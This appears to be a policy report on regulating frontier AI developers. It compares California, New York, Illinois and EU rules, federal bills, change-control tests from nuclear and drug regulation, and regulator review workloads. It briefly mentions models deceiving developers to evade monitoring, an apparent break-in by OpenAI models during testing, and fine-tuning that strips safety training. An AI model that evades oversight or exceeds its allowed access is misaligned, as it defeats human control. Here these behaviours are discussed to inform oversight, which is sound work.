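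In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Delaney and colleagues note that this version also describes precautions for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

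If a developer is inspected only against its own framework, it can weaken the framework and then pass without having improved anything. Competition is a serious reason for wanting to relax a framework, because a careful company that stops development may lose its influence without slowing anyone else. But it is a better reason for a common rule than for letting each company decide when to relax its own.

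ARI therefore separates two questions: whether the developer follows its framework, and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. It would let the regulator raise those standards in each review but never reduce the margin of safety they provide. The regulator could still relax specific technical requirements if advances in safety research made them unnecessary. These rules would address developers' worry about competitors in the United States, but not about those abroad.

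### Paperwork and practical checks

Critics can fairly say that inspecting a company's processes rewards good paperwork. A developer might have a well-written framework and complete minutes but still have a dangerous model. The FDA's experience with software companies supports this criticism, since its staff learned less from written procedures than from measures of performance over time.

Oversight of developers should include testing their models. ARI argues that model tests can show that a developer crossed one of its own danger thresholds and did nothing, while inspections can show that it never ran the tests it promised. Suppose a framework requires extra security for any model that solves more than 30 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer reports a score of 18, but government testers get 41 from the same model. Either the company tested badly or it left out its best results, and the inspector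 can investigate which.

Model tests can't verify a developer's claims about staff vetting or access to weights, but practical exercises can check some of them. With the company's agreement, a tester could try to copy a dummy file from the servers that hold the weights, or slip a harmless error into an AI agent's work to see whether reviewers catch it. Delaney and colleagues likewise put more trust in controls that a company regularly tests by trying to defeat them.

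Such exercises would be much less useful for judging the people in charge. A board that has always followed its safety officer's advice may stop doing so when a competitor is about to launch, and an inspector would have little way to predict this.

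## What present laws require of developers and of each model

The three state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, mainly require developers to publish documents and report certain events. None provides for regular government inspections, although Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028. The European Union requires developers to control the risks of their models as well as describe them.

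*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) distinguished two ways to write such requirements. A principle sets a broad aim, such as keeping AI systems safe and secure. A rule specifies what to do, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because safety practices were still immature, the paper recommended starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how developers applied them, and probably adding more rules over time.

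The state laws only partly follow this advice. They set precise rules about documents and deadlines but no general principle that a frontier model must be safe. Each large developer writes its own safety standard and must follow it.

### Frameworks and model reports in the states

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects. Six mainly concern the company: how it uses outside standards, updates the framework, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, governs itself and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must apply the other four to each model: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards for models that reach them, review before release or extensive internal use, and the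 use of outside assessors.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. So it could apparently weaken a precaution on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and not explain the change until the end of the month.

Every frontier developer must publish a model report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

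New York and Illinois copied most of these provisions. California's and New York's rules for frameworks and model reports differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster calls them identical. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. That could help New York's officials challenge a vague framework. The Illinois General Assembly also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily.

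The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duty to have a framework starts a year later. During 2027 a large developer apparently has to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice it will already have one because of California's law.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the law lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify what they claim. Verification is the weaker part, because SB 53 does not require an audit or provide for officials to test a model. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess, and that one of the choices it has to make early on is how detailed frameworks should be.

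### Internal use, incidents and employees

All three states require large developers to send a state agency a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree. The summaries are confidential and don't have to list every internal system.

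The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

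A company would therefore have no duty to report that a foreign government had stolen the weights of its best model, as long as the theft had not yet hurt anyone. The definition also helps explain why OpenAI arguably did not have to report its models' break-in during the summer of 2026. Unauthorised entry into another company's computers qualifies only if it also fits one of these descriptions.

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and New York's 72 hours can start at the same point. If a developer found strong evidence of an incident on 1 June but did not confirm it until 20 June, its report would be due in Illinois and New York by 4 June, but it could argue that it had until 5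 July in California. All three states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations of the law. The special protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who noticed a problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. In California, once an employee has shown that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the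 same action without the report.

New York's Act has no whistleblower section. This is a serious omission because the law relies on companies' own accounts, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company left a bad result out of its published summary.

### Registration and audits

New York's law differs most from California's in who administers it. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, created an office to administer it within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Alston & Bird points out that the department now has authority over AI developers outside finance. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, calls some provisions a "marked departure" from California's law.

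From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The statement need only give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus whatever else the office asks for. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act sets out no safety grounds on which the office could reject a statement. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change or a model changes owner. Illinois has a similar requirement with annual renewal.

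New York's office can also write rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication duties, such as requiring developers to provide information after an incident or to send their frameworks to the office. The Act does not mention minimum safety standards for models, so the office might get much better information from developers without being able to reject a well-described precaution as too weak.

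Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

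The auditor checks whether the firm complies with the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and internal use. The duties on incident reporting and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not formally have to check them. The auditor also does not have to test a model. If a developer promised 50 dangerous-capability tests and ran them all, it could pass even if the tests were too easy.

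California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, but it has not added an audit requirement to SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition suits an examination of the company better than a test of a model's capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that a Californian regime would further fragment AI rules while national and international standards were still developing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy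 Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

### The European split between framework and report

The EU's AI Act attaches its strictest duties to each general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

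The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

That chapter divides the work between a framework for the company and a report for each model. In the framework, the company sets out how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it considers acceptable, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible. In each model report, it applies this method to one model, gives the results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers can then check whether the company followed its own method, and the company doesn't have to invent a new one for every release.

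Both documents go to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code requires developers to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the American states, developers publish the documents but may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Outside researchers therefore get more information under the American approach, while the European regulator can see details that a company would not publish.

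The Code also goes further than the state laws by committing signatories to continue developing, offering or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, this is a principle. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk but has to justify them to a regulator that can disagree.

The table compares the main duties. The second column gives the object of each duty.

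| Duty | Owed for | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Firm | Publish and follow; review yearly | Same, "in detail" | Same as California | Submit to AI Office and follow |
| Model report | Model | Publish by deployment | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Submit to AI Office, normally by release |
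| Incident report | Firm, about its covered models | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Internal-use reporting | Firm | Summary every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Same as New York | No separate regular report |
| Security | Model weights | Describe and follow own practices | Same | Same | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure |
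| Whistleblower protection | Firm | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, through the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Outside review | Differs | Disclose any evaluators' role | Same | Annual audit of the firm | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |

Under the EU's Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for certain other serious harms. It must report the theft of a model's weights to the EU regulator within five days even if no one has been hurt, whereas the state laws don't require it to report such a theft.

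### From disclosure to required standards in federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. These duties would extend the strongest state requirements nationwide. The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce write rules setting minimum quality standards, a power that the state laws do not expressly give to anyone.

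Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing and standards, would certify auditors called "independent verification organizations", Cybersecurity Dive reports. They would audit compliance with the transparency requirements. But the relevant section is titled "audits and assessments", and the draft's defined terms include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The sponsors evidently intended to check more than whether companies had published the right documents.

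The two representatives and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill has a separate tier for "very large frontier developers", which have higher revenue and development spending. Licensed verification organisations would continually assess whether these companies' frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risks.

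Assessing whether a developer's framework is adequate could produce a very different result from checking whether the developer followed it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can solve 90 of 100 difficult hacking tasks. A new model solves 85, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An auditor checking compliance has to pass the developer because it followed its framework, but an assessor judging adequacy can object that the threshold of 90 is too high. Judging adequacy takes much more technical skill, and two assessors may disagree about the right threshold unless the government sets a minimum standard.

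The FRONTIER Act, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026), would override state laws that impose new substantive duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Any weakness in the federal standard would then matter more because states would have less room to correct it. Companies below the "very large" tier might also escape Illinois's audit requirement, depending on how courts read the provision.

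Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers the bill better than the June draft but in need of "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). ARI's own blueprint would set federal minimum standards for the framework's content but require only disclosure in its proposed filings on automated AI research. The regulator could still use a worrying figure in a filing as a reason to raise the standards.

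Developers' positions have also changed. Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal mostly concerned disclosure, calling for a published framework, system cards and a ban on false statements about compliance. In September 2026, according to Xinhua, OpenAI supported California's two auditing bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. That phrase leaves unclear whether developers would only have to test for dangerous capabilities or also meet a set standard of protection. Congress cannot assume that the industry agrees on mandatory rules, because later that month, according to WilmerHale, top AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight.

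### Duties that would work better elsewhere

Most of these laws and proposals regulate both the firm and its models, and some of their duties attach to the less suitable of the two. For example, the state laws require a framework to cover the protection of unreleased model weights, but they don't mention the training algorithms that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about. A thief who obtained a much better training method could use it to build a new model without taking any weights. A company-wide security duty could cover both weights and algorithms. It would also suit the way companies work, since several models may depend on the same servers, passwords and staff.

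Incident reporting should also attach more fully to the firm. State laws require reports only for incidents involving models above the compute threshold, though California and Illinois encourage reports about other models. If a covered developer lost control of a small reasoning model and someone died, the developer might have no duty to report it. Extending the duty to all of a covered developer's general-purpose models would probably add few reports, because the definition of an incident already excludes minor ones. California's whistleblower provisions are a precedent, because they protect reports of catastrophic risk from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold.

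Model reports would improve if legislatures required a risk summary for every model above the compute threshold. They could still reserve the broader governance duties for large companies. At present, only large developers have to summarise their risk assessments. A hypothetical open-weight lab with a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $90 million would have to publish its model's release date and languages, but nothing about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, a risk that doesn't depend on the lab's revenue.

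Smaller developers might object to the cost of testing. Hacking tests are cheap compared with training a frontier model, but biological tests that need specialist staff could cost far more, so a government laboratory might have to run some of them.

Reports on internal use would also be more useful if a new model could trigger one. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If summaries are due every 13 weeks, a six-week period that starts at a random time has about a 54 percent chance of containing no due date. The regulator might then learn of the internal risks only after the announcement. A better rule would require a short report when a company begins extensive internal use of a new model, and keep the quarterly summary to catch gradual changes. Developers should be able to identify when such use begins, since their frameworks already have to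 cover the review before it.

Outside review needs to cover both the firm and the model. Illinois's auditor will examine the company once a year, and between audits the company may release several models that no outsider had to test. The EU Code provides for independent evaluators to test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The Code has no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit. A developer that operates in both places may get both kinds of review, but the Illinois auditor is guaranteed access to the European test results only if they are reasonably necessary for checking compliance with the Illinois law.

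## Deciding when a changed model counts as new

California requires a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and the European Union requires a risk assessment of each model in its strictest class. To apply either rule, someone has to decide which changes create a new model. Developers often alter a model, or the tools and filters around it, several times a year.

### Reporting decisions instead of new models

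Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law can define well when a changed model counts as new. A developer can build a new system by fine-tuning an existing model, combining several models or writing a scaffold. If every small adjustment counted as a new model, developers would have to file reports constantly. More general criteria could easily miss dangerous changes, because nobody is sure which technical features create the serious risks.

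They suggest that a covered developer report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is training, storing or deploying, and on its tests and precautions. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. The duty would be the same whether the company called the decision a new model, an update or a new training method.

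A developer would still have to decide what counts as "substantial", and a reluctant one could dispute that word instead of "new model", but the dispute would at least be about danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities would remain hard to detect and measure.

Anthropic issues a system card with each release and a separate, periodic risk report on all its models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to the incidents in cybersecurity tests that developers disclosed over the summer, and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026). If a law required reports only on new models, a developer might not have to report a reassessment like this one.

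### Reactors

Nuclear regulators have a detailed test for changes. Each reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and works through the accidents it must withstand. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change the plant or procedures described in that report without approval only if the change doesn't alter the licence's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

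- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analysed (two criteria);
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety (two criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
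- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The operator must record why a change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

The criterion on methods would be useful in an AI law. It stops an operator from making a plant look safer by switching to a more generous calculation. It would likewise stop a developer that had tested its model with 50 million tokens per task from testing an update with 5 million and presenting the lower score as evidence of safety.

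The word "minimal" dates from a reform in 1999. Until then, operators needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to delete that term and allow minimal increases, and the Federal Register (1999) contains the final rule. Staff proposed to treat an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to a separate guideline value. If the calculated radiation dose was 15 units and the limit was 25, a change could add 1 unit. The NRC's advisory committee objected that the 10 percent figure lacked sufficient justification, although staff and industry had agreed to it.

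Small increases can also add up. Ten successive changes that each used 10 percent of the remaining gap would together use about 65 percent of the original gap. The rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety report, so the operator compares each new change with a plant that earlier changes have already brought closer to the limit.

Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let operators make more changes on their own. They could use estimates of the probability of core damage to show that a change increased risk only minimally. They could also adopt some new calculation methods without prior approval if they checked them through an NRC-approved programme. The NRC would then review the operator's process for validating simulations rather than each simulation, so some oversight of changes would shift from the product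 to the firm.

### Aircraft, drugs and medical devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a design change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved under an agreed method without first sending the FAA data on the change. For a major change, the company that holds the type certificate (the approval of the design) can apply to amend it. Anyone else needs a supplemental type certificate. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

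A company that installs satellite internet on another manufacturer's airliner, for example, may need a supplemental certificate. It has to show that the altered aircraft is still airworthy but doesn't have to certify the whole design again. A similar certificate could work for a company that substantially modifies another developer's AI model.

The FDA grades changes to an approved drug by their potential to harm its identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. If the potential is substantial, the company needs approval before it sells the changed drug. If it is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and waits 30 days or, for some changes, starts selling as soon as the agency receives the notice. If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its annual report.

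Drug labeling rules let a company add or strengthen a warning based on new safety information as soon as the FDA receives its notice, but generally require approval to weaken one. An AI law could likewise let a developer tighten a filter immediately but require review before the developer loosens it.

Makers of medical devices ordinarily need a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. Makers of AI devices often want to retrain their software on new data, which could mean repeated applications. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA asks that the plan describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

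Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated version catches at least as many strokes in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms. If an update passes, the company can release it without a new application. If it fails, or if the company wants to detect tumours as well, the plan doesn't cover the change.

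A frontier developer could write such a plan for routine fine-tuning or filter updates. Writing one for new weights would be much harder, because developers often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce.

### The tests in AI rules

SB 53 doesn't define "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes. The law requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a report. Two developers could therefore make the same change and only one report it. The attorney general could still hold each company to its published criteria. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they have even less guidance.

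The European Commission's guidelines treat nearly everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The threshold of one-third of the original training compute applies only when another company modifies the model.

The original developer still has to reconsider the risks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its argument for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the update before offering the changed version. This is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea, because the duty depends on the risk and not on whether the model is new.

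The Code also has a lighter path for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause a systemic risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must know of no change to the model's abilities, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A model that meets these conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluation. The conditions are sensible, but a lightweight benchmark may miss a new ability that appears only with a large token budget.

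### Changes made by other companies

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a legislature might hesitate to regulate everyone who modifies a model because there may be too many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023.

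Some of these modifications are cheap but can be dangerous. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training at low cost and left most of its abilities intact. In another study, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened safeguards. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

The EU's compute test would miss nearly all such cases. If someone used 10^23 operations to remove the refusals from a model trained with 3 × 10^26, that would be about 0.03 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The test avoids burdening thousands of small businesses, but it is a poor way to find dangerous modifications.

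Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if its changes have created an unacceptable risk, or are sufficiently likely to create one, and regulating the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. A law could use a general test, such as whether the modifier had reason to believe its changes were likely to make the risk unacceptable. This test would cover the person who removed the refusals, but other modifiers would be less sure whether it covered them.

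Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to require original developers to limit dangerous modifications. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk too far. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can test the result and refuse to run it, but the publisher of open weights can't. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This is a reason to keep any direct rules narrow for now.

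### A year of updates under three tests

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. With its safeguards off, the model solves 20 of 100 difficult hacking tasks, below the regulator's limit of 50. A classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, stops 99 percent of test attacks. The developer then makes five changes in a year.

| Update | Extra training (operations) | Hacking tasks solved | Attacks stopped |
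|---|---|---|---|
| February: fine-tune for legal work | 10^24 | 20 | 99% |
| April: longer context (more text at once) | 3 × 10^24 | 25 | 99% |
| June: access to a browser and programming tools | None | 36 | 99% |
| September: weaker classifier, to reduce false alarms | None | 36 | 96% |
| November: new weights from a new training run | 5 × 10^26 | 45 | 96% |

The next table applies the EU's compute fraction as if it covered the developer's own changes. It also adapts the reactor and drug tests, defining "minimal" for hacking scores as 10 percent of the remaining gap.

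| Update | One-third of original compute | Reactor test | Drug grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Same model | No approval | Annual report |
| Longer context | Same model | Approval | 30 days' notice |
| New tools | Same model | Approval | Approval |
| Weaker classifier | Same model | Approval | Approval |
| New weights | New model | Approval | Approval |

The compute test misses the weaker classifier, even though it lets through four times as many attacks as before. It also misses the new tools, which add 16 tasks to the original score when combined with the longer context. The reactor test catches both but requires approval for four of the five updates. Drug grading requires approval for only three because it lets the developer introduce the longer context after a short wait. A stricter reviewer might reasonably require approval for that change too.

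The reactor test also requires more precision than the measurements provide. The original gap is 30 tasks, so a minimal increase is at most 3. But a score near 20 percent on 100 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 4 tasks, so the developer could not reliably tell a minimal increase from chance variation. A regulator that wanted a threshold this fine would need many more tasks or repeated runs.

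The developer could also avoid approval by splitting a change into smaller updates. If it lengthened the context in three steps, with scores of 22, 24 and then 25, each increase would be within 10 percent of the remaining gap. An AI law could prevent this by requiring each update to be compared with the last version the regulator had fully assessed, rather than the one just before it.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

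Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls them "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), likewise describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

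The arrangement began with version 5 in June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable's place when classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities. In the more than 95 percent of sessions where this never happened, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The company also planned to offer some researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones, so the same weights would have supported three configurations.

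Anthropic has also changed the safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocked a known jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. In September, Fable 5.1 began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, although it was also better at hacking than its predecessor. Under a rule like the one for drug labels, Anthropic could have introduced the July classifier at once but would have needed approval for the September change.

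Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so they are one product for tests of dangerous abilities. Anyone who steals the weights gets the abilities of both, and assessors gain little by testing them twice with the safeguards off. Anthropic's system card for version 5.1 covers both configurations and notes which one each test used.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two products for decisions about who may use them. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. He also writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, an older model that answers in Fable's place. An assessment of Fable therefore has to include the fallback model.

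Anthropic could open Mythos 5.2 to the public without changing its weights. A compute test would not count this as a modification, and whether SB 53 required a new report could depend on Anthropic's own criteria. A regulator could avoid this gap by assessing the weights once and approving each configuration separately, including its safeguards, fallback model and permitted users. Anthropic could then give Mythos to another vetted laboratory under the existing approval, but would need a new one to release it to everyone.

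## Release frequency and the time a review takes

Under pre-approval, a developer may not release a model until a regulator has cleared it, as with a new drug. Whether an AI regulator could keep up depends on how many models it receives, how long it spends on each and how many people it employs.

### How often developers release models

OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of the company's releases to software developers, includes five flagship models from the past year. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 24 April, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The gaps between them were 84, 50, 76 and 56 days, an average of about nine and a half weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra has followed. The list also includes at least 16 smaller, specialised or more powerful versions, not counting voice, image and video models.

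The next table counts releases by six developers from March to November 2026. A flagship here is a model that its developer presented as its strongest or nearly strongest general-purpose model. Two products with the same weights, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, count once. The figures draw on OpenAI's list, a copy of Google's release notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and a tracker run by the company Evertune, excluding a few of the tracker's doubtful entries for Meta.

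| Developer | Flagships | Smaller, specialised or updated versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| Google | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

These are minimum figures, and someone else might classify several models differently. They imply about 27 flagships a year, or 67 models if every version counts. Chinese laboratories other than DeepSeek would add more. LLM Gateway's *AI models released in 2026* lists 111 models from 18 providers by August, or roughly 170 a year, but it includes image and video models. An illustrative figure of 40 a year is therefore reasonable for a regime that covers flagships from all the leading laboratories and a few of the more important variants.

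Releases also come in clusters. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released ten text models between them, almost twice the monthly average in the table.

### How long reviews take

The FDA aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months under standard review or six under priority review. Both periods start after a 60-day check of the application, so the company waits about 12 or eight months after applying. If the FDA refuses the drug and the company applies again, the wait can be many months longer.

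Reviews of reactors and aircraft take longer. NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor design at the end of 2016. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its technical review in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, about six years after the application. The Federal Aviation Administration has said that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years.

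AI evaluators have usually had days or weeks to test a model before its release. METR did its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 in three weeks, and the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers had only days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system. OpenAI gave a limited group access on 26 June and released the model generally 13 days later. According to Evertune's dates, Google also waited 13 days this autumn between offering a frontier model to vetted cybersecurity defenders and releasing it broadly.

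| Review | Typical time |
|---|---|
| AI model, outside testing before release | Days to a few weeks |
| New drug, priority | 8 months from application |
| New drug, standard | 12 months from application |
| Reactor design (NuScale) | About 6 years |
| New type of aircraft | 5 to 9 years |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Aircraft certification runs alongside design and testing, so the manufacturer doesn't wait nine years with a finished product. The FDA's review period starts only after years of trials. An AI regulator could copy the aircraft approach by examining a developer's security and test plans during pretraining, leaving only the tests of the finished model for the end.

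### The size of the queue

The average number of reviews under way equals the number of releases per year multiplied by the length of a review in years. If developers submit 40 models a year and each review takes 30 days, the regulator has about 3 reviews under way at once (40 × 30/365). If each review takes ten months, it has about 33 (40 × 10/12). The following table varies both inputs.

| Releases per year | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | 10 months |
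|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| 67 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 56 |
| 170 | 7 | 14 | 42 | 142 |

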